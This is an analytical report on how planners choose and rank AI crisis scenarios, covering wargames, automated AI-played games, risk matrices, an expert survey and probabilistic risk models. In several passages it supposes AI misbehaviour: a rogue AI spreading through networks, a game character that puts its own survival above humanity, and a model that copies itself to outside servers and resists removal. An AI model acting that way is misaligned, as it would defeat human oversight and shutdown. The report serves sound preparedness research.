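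Much of the discussion was about whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, because the two called for incompatible responses. Players wanted to act forcefully against China if it was responsible, and deter it from moving in the Taiwan Strait, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was spreading. They looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but players thought the government had little ability to do so selectively.

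Exercises are best at producing this kind of finding. If nobody in the room knows how to carry out a step, the plan has a gap, and one session is enough to prove it. But the players may not know about all the powers their government has. Of the 50 participants in the four sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former government participants were in the same session. Organisers should therefore check each apparent gap against actual laws and plans afterwards.

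All four groups wanted a shutdown, but with so few groups, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such groups that would want one runs from about 40% to 100%. Even that range assumes that the groups were a random sample, whereas RAND chose people with an interest in AI or national security. The exercise also provides no evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the organisers decided that it would happen.

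In both sets of RAND exercises, the events of the second turn did not depend on what the players decided in the first. This makes the sessions easier to compare, but each scenario followed only one path. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre on advanced AI has run hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once a scenario has been run enough times. That would be much stronger evidence than four sessions, especially if the scenario stayed the same. They made small changes to this scenario over the course of the sessions.

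### Races and rogue AIs

The 43 Intelligence Rising games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and usually had eight to 12 players. Companies almost always raced one another when they made their research public. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. This made the facilitators considerably more worried about a real war over AI. International agreements were hard to reach, and players often cheated on them. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events.

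These patterns are useful as scenarios but are much weaker evidence of what governments and companies would do, because some of them follow from the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that government policy was mostly slow and reactive. Real governments may well behave like this, but the game gives little independent support for that conclusion.

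The players and record-keeping also limit what the series can show. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which is unusually concerned about AI risk. Facilitators noticed that China's government tended to be more consistent than America's in the games, but this may reflect how mostly Western players imagine China's government, since 21 games took place in the UK, seven in the US, eight online and none in China. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the analysis. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

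Some newer games take their opening from *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI speeds up its own development. *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a Munich session, gives the starting point as April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. According to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for another session, players take roles such as the US government, a company's safety team, the press and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

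In these games, the AI can be the red team. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. A dice roll at the start determined his character's values: it wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Rolling dice is a clever approach because the group can start playing without first agreeing on whether AI will be aligned, which no one can settle. Organisers could also repeat the game with each possible result.

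Adler also points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would devise. A Russia specialist can imitate a Russian general fairly well, but nobody can imitate an opponent much cleverer than themselves. A team that beats a human-played AI has therefore shown only that its plan works against strategies a human can think of.

A wargame's opening can also determine much of its outcome. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX* describes an earlier game in which the US executive was far more competent and worried about AI than the writer expected in reality, and led an international agreement to pause. Such a game can explore how a pause might work or fail, but not whether a government would try one.

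### Exercises by governments and companies

US agencies have published less about what their players did. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two exercises by the US cybersecurity agency on security incidents that involve AI. The first brought more than 50 experts to Microsoft's offices for four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In the second, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together during an incident. Testing a playbook is a narrower task than exploring the future, but it lets organisers see which instructions people fail to follow and rewrite them.

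*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which US representatives considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

AI companies hold their own exercises in private. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think such an event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The companies know more than anyone about their unreleased models, so outsiders may be missing some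 of the best-informed scenarios.

Cyberattacks also dominate the publicly described exercises. They are the subject of both sets of RAND exercises, the CISA series and the lawmakers' game. This focus may be reasonable, since AI-enabled cyberattacks are already happening, but it resembles the bias towards terrorism in FEMA's planning scenarios. A government that based its list of missing capabilities on these exercises would learn a lot about shutting down networks but very little about responding to other threats, such as an engineered pathogen.

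### AI as the adversary

An AI red team needs no travel budget and can play at any hour, so organisers could afford to run more sessions. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 test by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russian team run by ChatGPT 4.0, which was well behind the newest models even then. In its prompt, the institute specified how much weight the model should give to Russia's various priorities and institutions, and included a penalty for escalation.

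The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, with a naval escort. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. This divided the allied attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. Finding specific combinations of moves that divide allies is a large part of a red team's purpose.

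Four Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought the AI was too rational. For example, it never made a nuclear threat or lashed out. Wolfe suggests that the penalty in the prompt may have encouraged caution, and that language models tend towards sensible, consensus-style answers. One session isn't enough to separate the effects of these two causes. The AI also made factual mistakes. It justified a "safety zone" with a maritime convention that doesn't allow for one, an error the Latvian attaché spotted, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

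Wolfe concludes that the AI produced the kind of difficult trade-offs a human red team would. That is plausible, but the exercise had no human red team for comparison, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI. A blind comparison would be fairer, as it would be for AI-written submissions to a horizon scan.

AI seems less reliable as an umpire or as a player of games with detailed rules. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, also in November 2025. When AI played the entire game alone, the story was coherent but the game had critical procedural failures. In a second phase, AI helped human players. It explained the rules well but was weaker at carrying them out, and rewriting them in a structured format improved its performance considerably. The AI-only result should worry anyone who plans to rely on automated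 games, because a reader could easily mistake a convincing story for a valid one.

Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports on plans for US Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament may soon provide evidence from a series of matches against the same opponent, which the Arctic game lacked.

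### Do AI players escalate?

Several researchers have found that language models escalate readily in simulated crises. League and Dawson cite work by Kenneth Payne in which 95% of simulations included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. If this is a fixed tendency of the models, automated games will greatly overstate the danger of war.

Their own games raise doubts about that explanation. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and at first chose their own goals. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second version, League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

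League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so their result might differ from his because of the menu, the goals or something else. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and a single scenario, varying only the menu and the goals.

For now, it is safest to assume that instructions strongly affect how an AI player behaves. An AI penalized for escalation was too cautious to play Russia convincingly, and one ordered to win a dispute started a nuclear war. If a planner tells an AI player to act as a rogue system that wants power at any cost, a violent ending is mostly a result of the prompt.

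### Thousands of automated plays

Software can now play a whole wargame without people. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system of this kind that they built at IQT, which works with US intelligence agencies. Language models play the teams and the umpire, which is prompted to combine the players' plans into a story and include unexpected consequences. One exercise about an AI incident took less than a minute on a home computer's graphics card, while a small group of people might take 20 minutes or more.

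Hogan and Brennen also ran a territorial dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. The difference between one and 14 is too large to be chance, but the one between one and four could easily be. The hawks were instructed to pursue their goals even if it meant war, so the result shows that the model followed its instructions, which is useful to know but isn't a finding about international politics. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously.

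Thousands of such runs may cover fewer possibilities than their number suggests if the model tends to repeat the same choices. In the game with 531,441 paths, 10,000 runs with completely random moves would visit about 9,900 different paths. Now suppose that at each of the game's 12 decisions (three teams, four turns), a model picks one of the three options 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. About 28% of the runs would follow exactly the same path, and all 10,000 together would visit only about 1,200. More runs would eventually reach other paths, but they would not add options that the model never produces.

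Models do have habits of this kind. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. In a trial reported in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), AI assistants with supposedly personalised characters behaved surprisingly alike. The small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character should not have, though a larger model did so less. The problem may be smaller in today's models, but a more capable model can still favour some choices regardless of the scenario.

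League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the average very precise but leaves it wrong. Human players are biased too, but their biases differ somewhat, so a new group adds some variety, while a new run of the same model changes only the random choices. If the same model is also the umpire, it may favor plans it would have made itself.

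Still, AI players can suggest moves that people overlook. In a game that Brennan and colleagues ran in April 2025, six people worked with AI assistants. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had proposed a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. Nobody judged whether the new ideas were good.

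The simplest way for a planner to measure whether automation widens coverage is to have people play a scenario perhaps 20 times, run it thousands of times with AI, and list the distinct kinds of move in each set. Moves that only the people made would show what the model misses. Specialists could review the moves that only the model made and discard the impossible ones. The planner could then repeat the comparison with models from different developers, several prompts and a different model as umpire. If a new model adds many plausible moves, the earlier runs were far from covering the possibilities. If it adds almost none, further runs are probably a waste of money, and the planner's time is better spent deciding which of the paths already found deserve a plan.

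## Ranking scenarios: expert surveys and tests of plans

Most organisations choose which scenarios to plan for by multiplying each one's likelihood by its impact and starting with the highest result. This result is the expected loss, which is the average loss if the same situation recurred many times. The table shows this calculation for three invented scenarios over the next five years.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
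|---|---|---|---|
| The main AI providers fail together | 30% | $8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid | 4% | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| A model copies itself to outside servers and resists removal | 0.5% | $200 billion | $1 billion |

The outage comes first and the escaped model last, but it takes little to change that order.

### How easily the order reverses

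The 0.5% likelihood of an escape is only an estimate. If experts consider 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% equally plausible, the middle value is still 0.5%, but the expected loss depends on the average, which is 1.85%. That raises the expected loss to $3.7 billion and moves the escaped model from last place to first. The outage changes much less, because a likelihood of 30% can't rise tenfold. If experts consider 15%, 30% and 60% equally plausible, the outage's expected loss is $2.8 billion.

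Ranking by best guesses therefore tends to put poorly understood catastrophes too low. When scenarios are ranked by averages, however, a single pessimist can put one at the top of the list. Here the 5% estimate alone supplies 90% of the average, so the group should find out what that person's estimate is based on.

Organisations rarely have numbers even this precise, so they sort likelihoods and impacts into bands. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the five likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Suppose a planner numbers these from 1 to 5 and does the same with five bands for losses: below $100 million, up to $1 billion, up to $10 billion, up to $100 billion, and above. Multiplying each scenario's two band numbers gives the outage 15 points, the grid attack 12 and the escaped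 model 10, the same order as before.

A fourth scenario, with a 6% chance of a $12 billion loss, has an expected loss of $720 million, the smallest of the four. But it just reaches the fourth band on both scales, so multiplying the band numbers gives it a score of 16 and puts it first. Adding the band numbers suits these scales better, because each step up a scale multiplies the probability or the loss, but the fourth scenario still ties for first. The bands are too wide, so a scenario in the fourth band on both scales can have an expected loss anywhere from $500 million to $25 billion.

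Scenarios can also share a cause. Suppose the grid attack and the escaped model both depend on poorly monitored cloud computers. Monitoring that prevented both would save $3 billion in expected losses, more than preventing the outage would, even though each ranks below the outage in the original table. Correlation doesn't by itself change the total expected loss, but it raises the total if crises that strike together cause more damage than the same crises years apart. That seems likely when the same few specialists have to respond to both.

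### Risk matrices and their critics

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, impact on the other, and a colour or priority in each cell. Many organisations use risk matrices, partly because they need little data. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can receive the same rating, a problem called range compression, and two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also argues that organisations can't use the categories to allocate resources effectively.

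His most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the example behind it. The matrix has two levels, low and high, on each axis. A hazard that is low on both axes is rated a low risk, and one that is high on a single axis is rated a medium risk. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, the cut-off is 0.5, and every hazard's two values add up to 0.75. The size of the risk is the product of the two values. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with a product of 0.14, while one with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, with a product of 0.065. Every medium risk in this set is smaller than every low one, so a random ranking would be more accurate.

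Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common in practice, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested it on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), and risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix still ranked medium risks above low ones. It misranked risks only when the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions without determining them.

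According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Levine responded to Cox by proposing logarithmic scales to reduce range compression, while Ball and Watt went further than Cox, objecting that a sensible allocation of resources depends on far more than likelihood and consequence. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, acknowledges Cox's objections but finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is much more critical, noting that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. Data on AI catastrophes are similarly scarce, but that scarcity is also a reason to distrust the ratings that go into the matrix.

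An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, based on 30 papers that demonstrate matrices and promote them as best practice, lists another known flaw, "centering bias", in which raters avoid the ends of a scale. This would be particularly harmful in a list of AI crises, since rare catastrophes belong at the ends.

People also misread matrices. Holly Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 participants, using imaginary flood risks. A matrix was not always easier to understand than a short paragraph of text. Participants did better when the labels on the axes grew in proportion to the quantities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. Labels are easy to change, so there is little reason not to use proportional ones.

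A matrix seems good enough for separating scenarios that need attention soon from those that can wait, but it can't show which of two serious scenarios is worse. A planner who needs to know that should record the estimated range behind each rating and compare the ranges.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 groups of risk in the MIT repository. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

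For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisational-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. Each expert did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no further AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). The experts could revise their answers between rounds.

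Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). No risk fell below 5% in either condition. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

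| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

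The scores barely determine the order of the top risks. Three tie at 3.49, and the fourth is only 0.02 behind. That gap would close if the fourth risk's raters moved, on average, two of their 100 points up by one level. The groups that rated each risk also differed somewhat. For example, 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities but only 68 in competitive dynamics, so a small gap may reflect who answered.

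The chances of catastrophe don't settle the order either, since all five intervals include a figure of about 17% or 18%. If the intervals are treated as independent, there is only about a 55% chance that experts like these would rank dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks. Although the intervals overlap, the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 15 points. The survey can therefore distinguish some risks from others, but it can't reliably rank the top three.

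The ranking also depends on the question asked. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but comes fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. When all 272 experts, including non-specialists, picked the three risks that most concerned them, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

Mean severity is a poor guide for planners who care most about catastrophes. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, defined as one to 99 casualties, has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of causing negligible harm and of killing more than a million people. The levels also mix kinds of harm that may not be equivalent. If a million deaths are as bad as a $100 billion loss, each death is valued at $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they value safety measures. The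 financial scale also has a gap. Severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure how wrong those experts could be. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the participants rated the areas they work in. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief and use 10% only as a convenient reference point. They also warn that the low score for AI welfare doesn't mean the issue is unimportant, because the severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems.

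Mitigations change the ranking considerably. Competitive dynamics falls by about 10 points to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%. Planners should look mainly at the remaining risk when preparing for crises, and at the reduction when deciding what to prevent. But the survey's description of mitigations was deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another a voluntary code. It also had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can't show where money would achieve most.

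The experts also judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. The experts agreed mainly on extreme ratings. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the survey's test for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

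### Why the percentages can't be added up

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, with the same few events counted in every figure, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they warn against inferring from the 18 figures that a catastrophe is likely.

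The survey's weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap heavily. The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while dangerous capabilities covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both. The survey's supplement describes the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text states that these two categories overlap in practice.

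Other categories are causes of a crisis rather than kinds of crisis. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators have no power to test it, the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and a small group uses it to start a pandemic. Experts could count this one event under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Adding the four figures would count the pandemic four times, and so would dividing a budget in proportion to them.

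How a list divides the risks also affects their rank. In the question about top concerns, 22.1% of experts chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality. If these had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both, and it could easily have come first. Like the repository, the survey is more useful for checking a scenario list than for ranking one, because its categories are broad. The weapons and cyberattacks category, for instance, includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot.

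To avoid double counting, experts in a future survey could first estimate the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, then divide that figure among scenarios by how likely each is to happen first. An expert who gave 20% overall might assign 8% to an engineered pandemic, 7% to a cyberattack and 5% to everything else. These figures add up to the original 20%, and the 5% shows how much of the risk the expert thinks comes from scenarios missing from the list.

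### Breaking a scenario into steps

Engineers have long estimated the chance of rare accidents by dividing them into steps that are easier to judge, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and particularly to a 1975 study of American reactors that was the first to use the method's two main tools on a large scale.

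An event tree starts with an initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance over five years that a model copies itself to outside servers. Monitoring detects an escape within a day 70% of the time, and after a detection the authorities shut down the copies 80% of the time. The crisis continues if monitoring fails (30% of escapes) or if it works but the shutdown fails (14%). Together these make up 44% of escapes, so the overall chance of a continuing crisis is 4.4% over the five years.

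The tree also shows which improvement would help most. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% would cut the overall chance to 2.8%, while a shutdown procedure that always worked after a detection would cut it only to 3%. These percentages are invented, but a planner can repeat the comparison with other values to see whether improving detection still helps more.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm, here copies of the model that nobody can stop, and uses AND and OR to connect the failures that could cause it. It is used to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are sufficient for the harm. The two in this example are an escape with failed detection and an escape with a failed shutdown. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such sets to decide which paths to quantify and mitigate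 first. It also describes the bow-tie diagram, which places a fault tree of causes before a central event, such as the loss of control over an AI agent, and an event tree of consequences after it.

Both kinds of tree become misleading if analysts treat related steps as independent. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The attack succeeds 0.1% of the time if the steps are independent, but 10% of the time if an AI that can manage one step can manage all three. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because capabilities tend to improve together. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

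A Bayesian network can include these connections by recording how the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. A copula describes how several uncertain quantities vary together without claiming that one causes another. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values at random thousands of times and counts the outcomes. But analysts have to estimate the connections too, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

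*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies these tools to a delivery business with three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them). Because data on AI failures is scarce, Perrier borrows "lookalike" data from similar processes. For a warehouse run by AI, an analyst could start with the record of older robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure. The resulting model can represent an AI that does better on average but occasionally fails much more badly. The approach seems reasonable for delays and costs, but estimates of catastrophic risk depend almost entirely on the small probability that the analyst added by judgment.

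AI systems also fit the method less well than reactors do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and lines with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system can also fail in ways that nobody put in the tree. The paper's version of the method therefore starts from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and traces how each could lead to harm. Assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down their assumptions.

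When nobody has relevant data, broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 0.37%. But according to Touzet and colleagues, the framework combines the two sets of bands in a matrix, so Cox's criticisms still apply to its final ratings. The framework's main advantage over an ordinary matrix is the written reasoning, which lets a second assessor dispute a particular step.

### Probabilities that nobody can check yet

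Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to identify gaps in AI risk modelling. Their review found that scenarios for AI catastrophes have become increasingly sophisticated, but that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance systematically. The shortage of methods is the main obstacle to ranking. A year earlier, Touzet and colleagues had found that researchers usually write scenarios and estimate risks separately, so they often quantify what they can measure instead of what matters most in the scenario.

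Tests of AI models mostly measure capability. A model may solve 60% of a set of hacking problems, but the danger also depends on who wants to attack, what they could already do without AI, and how well the target defends itself. Experts can estimate these other factors, but few people know both the relevant field and what current AI can do. Some teams use language models as substitute experts. Jackson and colleagues call some of the results promising, but warn that the method is partly circular because the systems being assessed help assess themselves.

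Every model also leaves out scenarios. If five modelled scenarios have a combined chance of 2% and the omitted ones would add another 6%, the model understates the danger by a factor of four, and readers can't tell this from its output. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest reading many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government compare two precautions or identify the main paths to harm, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

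Estimates are also very hard to check. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 3%. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the first model by less than two to one. Analysts can test parts of a model sooner. For example, they can run an experiment to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. They can also change each input and see whether the ranking changes.

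The most useful suggestion for planners is to build several models with different assumptions. Two models may produce very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the value of two precautions in the same order. A planner can then act on that ranking without knowing which damage estimate is more accurate. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models relied on the same experts or left out the same scenarios.

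### Finding where a plan fails

Scenario discovery avoids some of these problems by starting with a plan instead of a list of probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 2000s for decisions such as long-term water planning. The analyst chooses a plan, defines what counts as failure, and lists the uncertain factors with a range for each. A computer then simulates the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures that combine different values of those factors. Another program searches the results for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share, often by narrowing the ranges step by step to exclude futures in which the plan works.

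Suppose a government tests its plan for an escaped AI model in 1,000 simulated futures and the plan fails in 200. The search finds that most failures occur when detection takes more than 48 hours and copies of the model are in at least three countries. Both conditions hold in 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them.

The method has two measures of how well such conditions describe the failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that meet the conditions, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. This is narrower than the coverage of a scenario list, because it counts only simulated failures. *Density* is the plan's failure rate among futures that meet the conditions, here 150 out of 180, or 83%. Coverage and density correspond to recall and precision, with simulated failures in place of real crises.

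Raising density usually lowers coverage. Adding a third condition, such as having no legal power to shut down the servers, might leave 100 futures, with the plan failing in 95 of them. Density rises to 95%, but coverage falls to 47.5%. An analyst who wants a clear scenario for an exercise might prefer the narrower description, while one looking for everything that could defeat the plan would prefer the broader one.

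This method can produce a very different ranking from multiplying likelihood by impact. A severe and fairly likely scenario may need no further work because the existing plan handles it, while a less likely one may show that the plan is useless. If analysts had simulated the UK's pandemic plans with different shares of transmission coming from people without symptoms, for example, they might have found that the plans failed whenever that share was high. Officials could then have asked whether such a disease was plausible, an easier question than how likely it was.

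Density depends on the ranges the analyst chose and how often the analyst sampled each part of them, so it isn't a probability. A plan that fails in 20% of the simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of failing. Someone still has to judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of a better plan, but that judgment concerns only a few specific conditions. It sometimes hardly matters, because a cheap change that removes most of the failures may be worth making even if the conditions are improbable.

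The greater difficulty for AI crises is that the method needs a simulation. Water planners can model rainfall and demand using decades of records, but nobody has comparable records for estimating how fast an escaped model would spread or how quickly governments would cooperate. Wargames could suggest the factors and some plausible responses, but an analyst would still have to guess many of the relationships between them. A simple model with wide ranges for its inputs is probably the best place to start, since it can reveal a plan that fails under almost any assumptions.

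### Choosing a few scenarios that differ

Even a reliable ranking would not show which five or ten scenarios to prepare for, because the top scenarios may be nearly the same. The table below lists four invented scenarios in order of expected loss, with the government capabilities that each would test.

| Rank | Scenario | Capabilities it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack on the power grid | Network shutdown, attribution, backup power |
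| 2 | Attack on banks | Network shutdown, attribution, public messaging |
| 3 | Escaped model | Network shutdown, orders to cloud companies, foreign liaison |
| 4 | Engineered pathogen | Disease surveillance, vaccines, public messaging, foreign liaison |

If a planner has time for three scenarios, a better procedure than taking the top three is to pick the one that tests the most capabilities, then repeatedly add the one that tests the most new ones. This selects the pathogen, the grid attack and the escaped model, which together test all eight capabilities. The top three would test only six, missing disease surveillance and vaccines. The attack on banks ranks second but tests nothing that the selected three don't.

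Mathematicians have proved that this procedure always achieves at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would, though it doesn't always find that best set. It also works for thousands of scenarios, too many to compare by hand. The planner can give more weight to capabilities that would prevent larger losses, or can count the different ways a plan fails instead of counting capabilities.

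The last column is hard to fill in. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios and capabilities would provide enough material for a real version of this table, but most of the ratings are still missing. The team could start by marking each capability as needed or not needed, which would probably be enough to reveal near-duplicate scenarios, and then carefully rate only the scenarios that remain after removing them.

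It also makes sense to reserve a place or two for scenarios that score poorly on average but that a few well-informed people consider the most dangerous. A different kind of threat is more likely to reveal a missing capability than another version of a familiar one. Before reserving a place, the planner could ask these people for checkable forecasts of what they expect to see within the next year if they are right.

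## Controlled experiments on forecasting accuracy

Researchers have run almost no controlled experiments on forecasting AI catastrophes, so the most relevant experiments concern pay disputes, takeover bids and the possible break-up of Canada. In some, people who acted out a conflict correctly predicted its outcome about twice as often as people who only thought about it. In others, experts who imagined detailed futures became worse at judging how likely each one was.

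### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. Green used six real conflicts, most of them disguised, and gave all participants the same list of possible decisions for each.

In one of the conflicts, nurses had gone on strike because managers had offered them a smaller pay rise than other staff. Groups of five, mostly students, played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read a description of one role, got into character and only then read about the dispute. The two sides bargained, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and had to accept the mediator's help if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Afterwards they marked the option on the list that matched their decision. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had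 reached.

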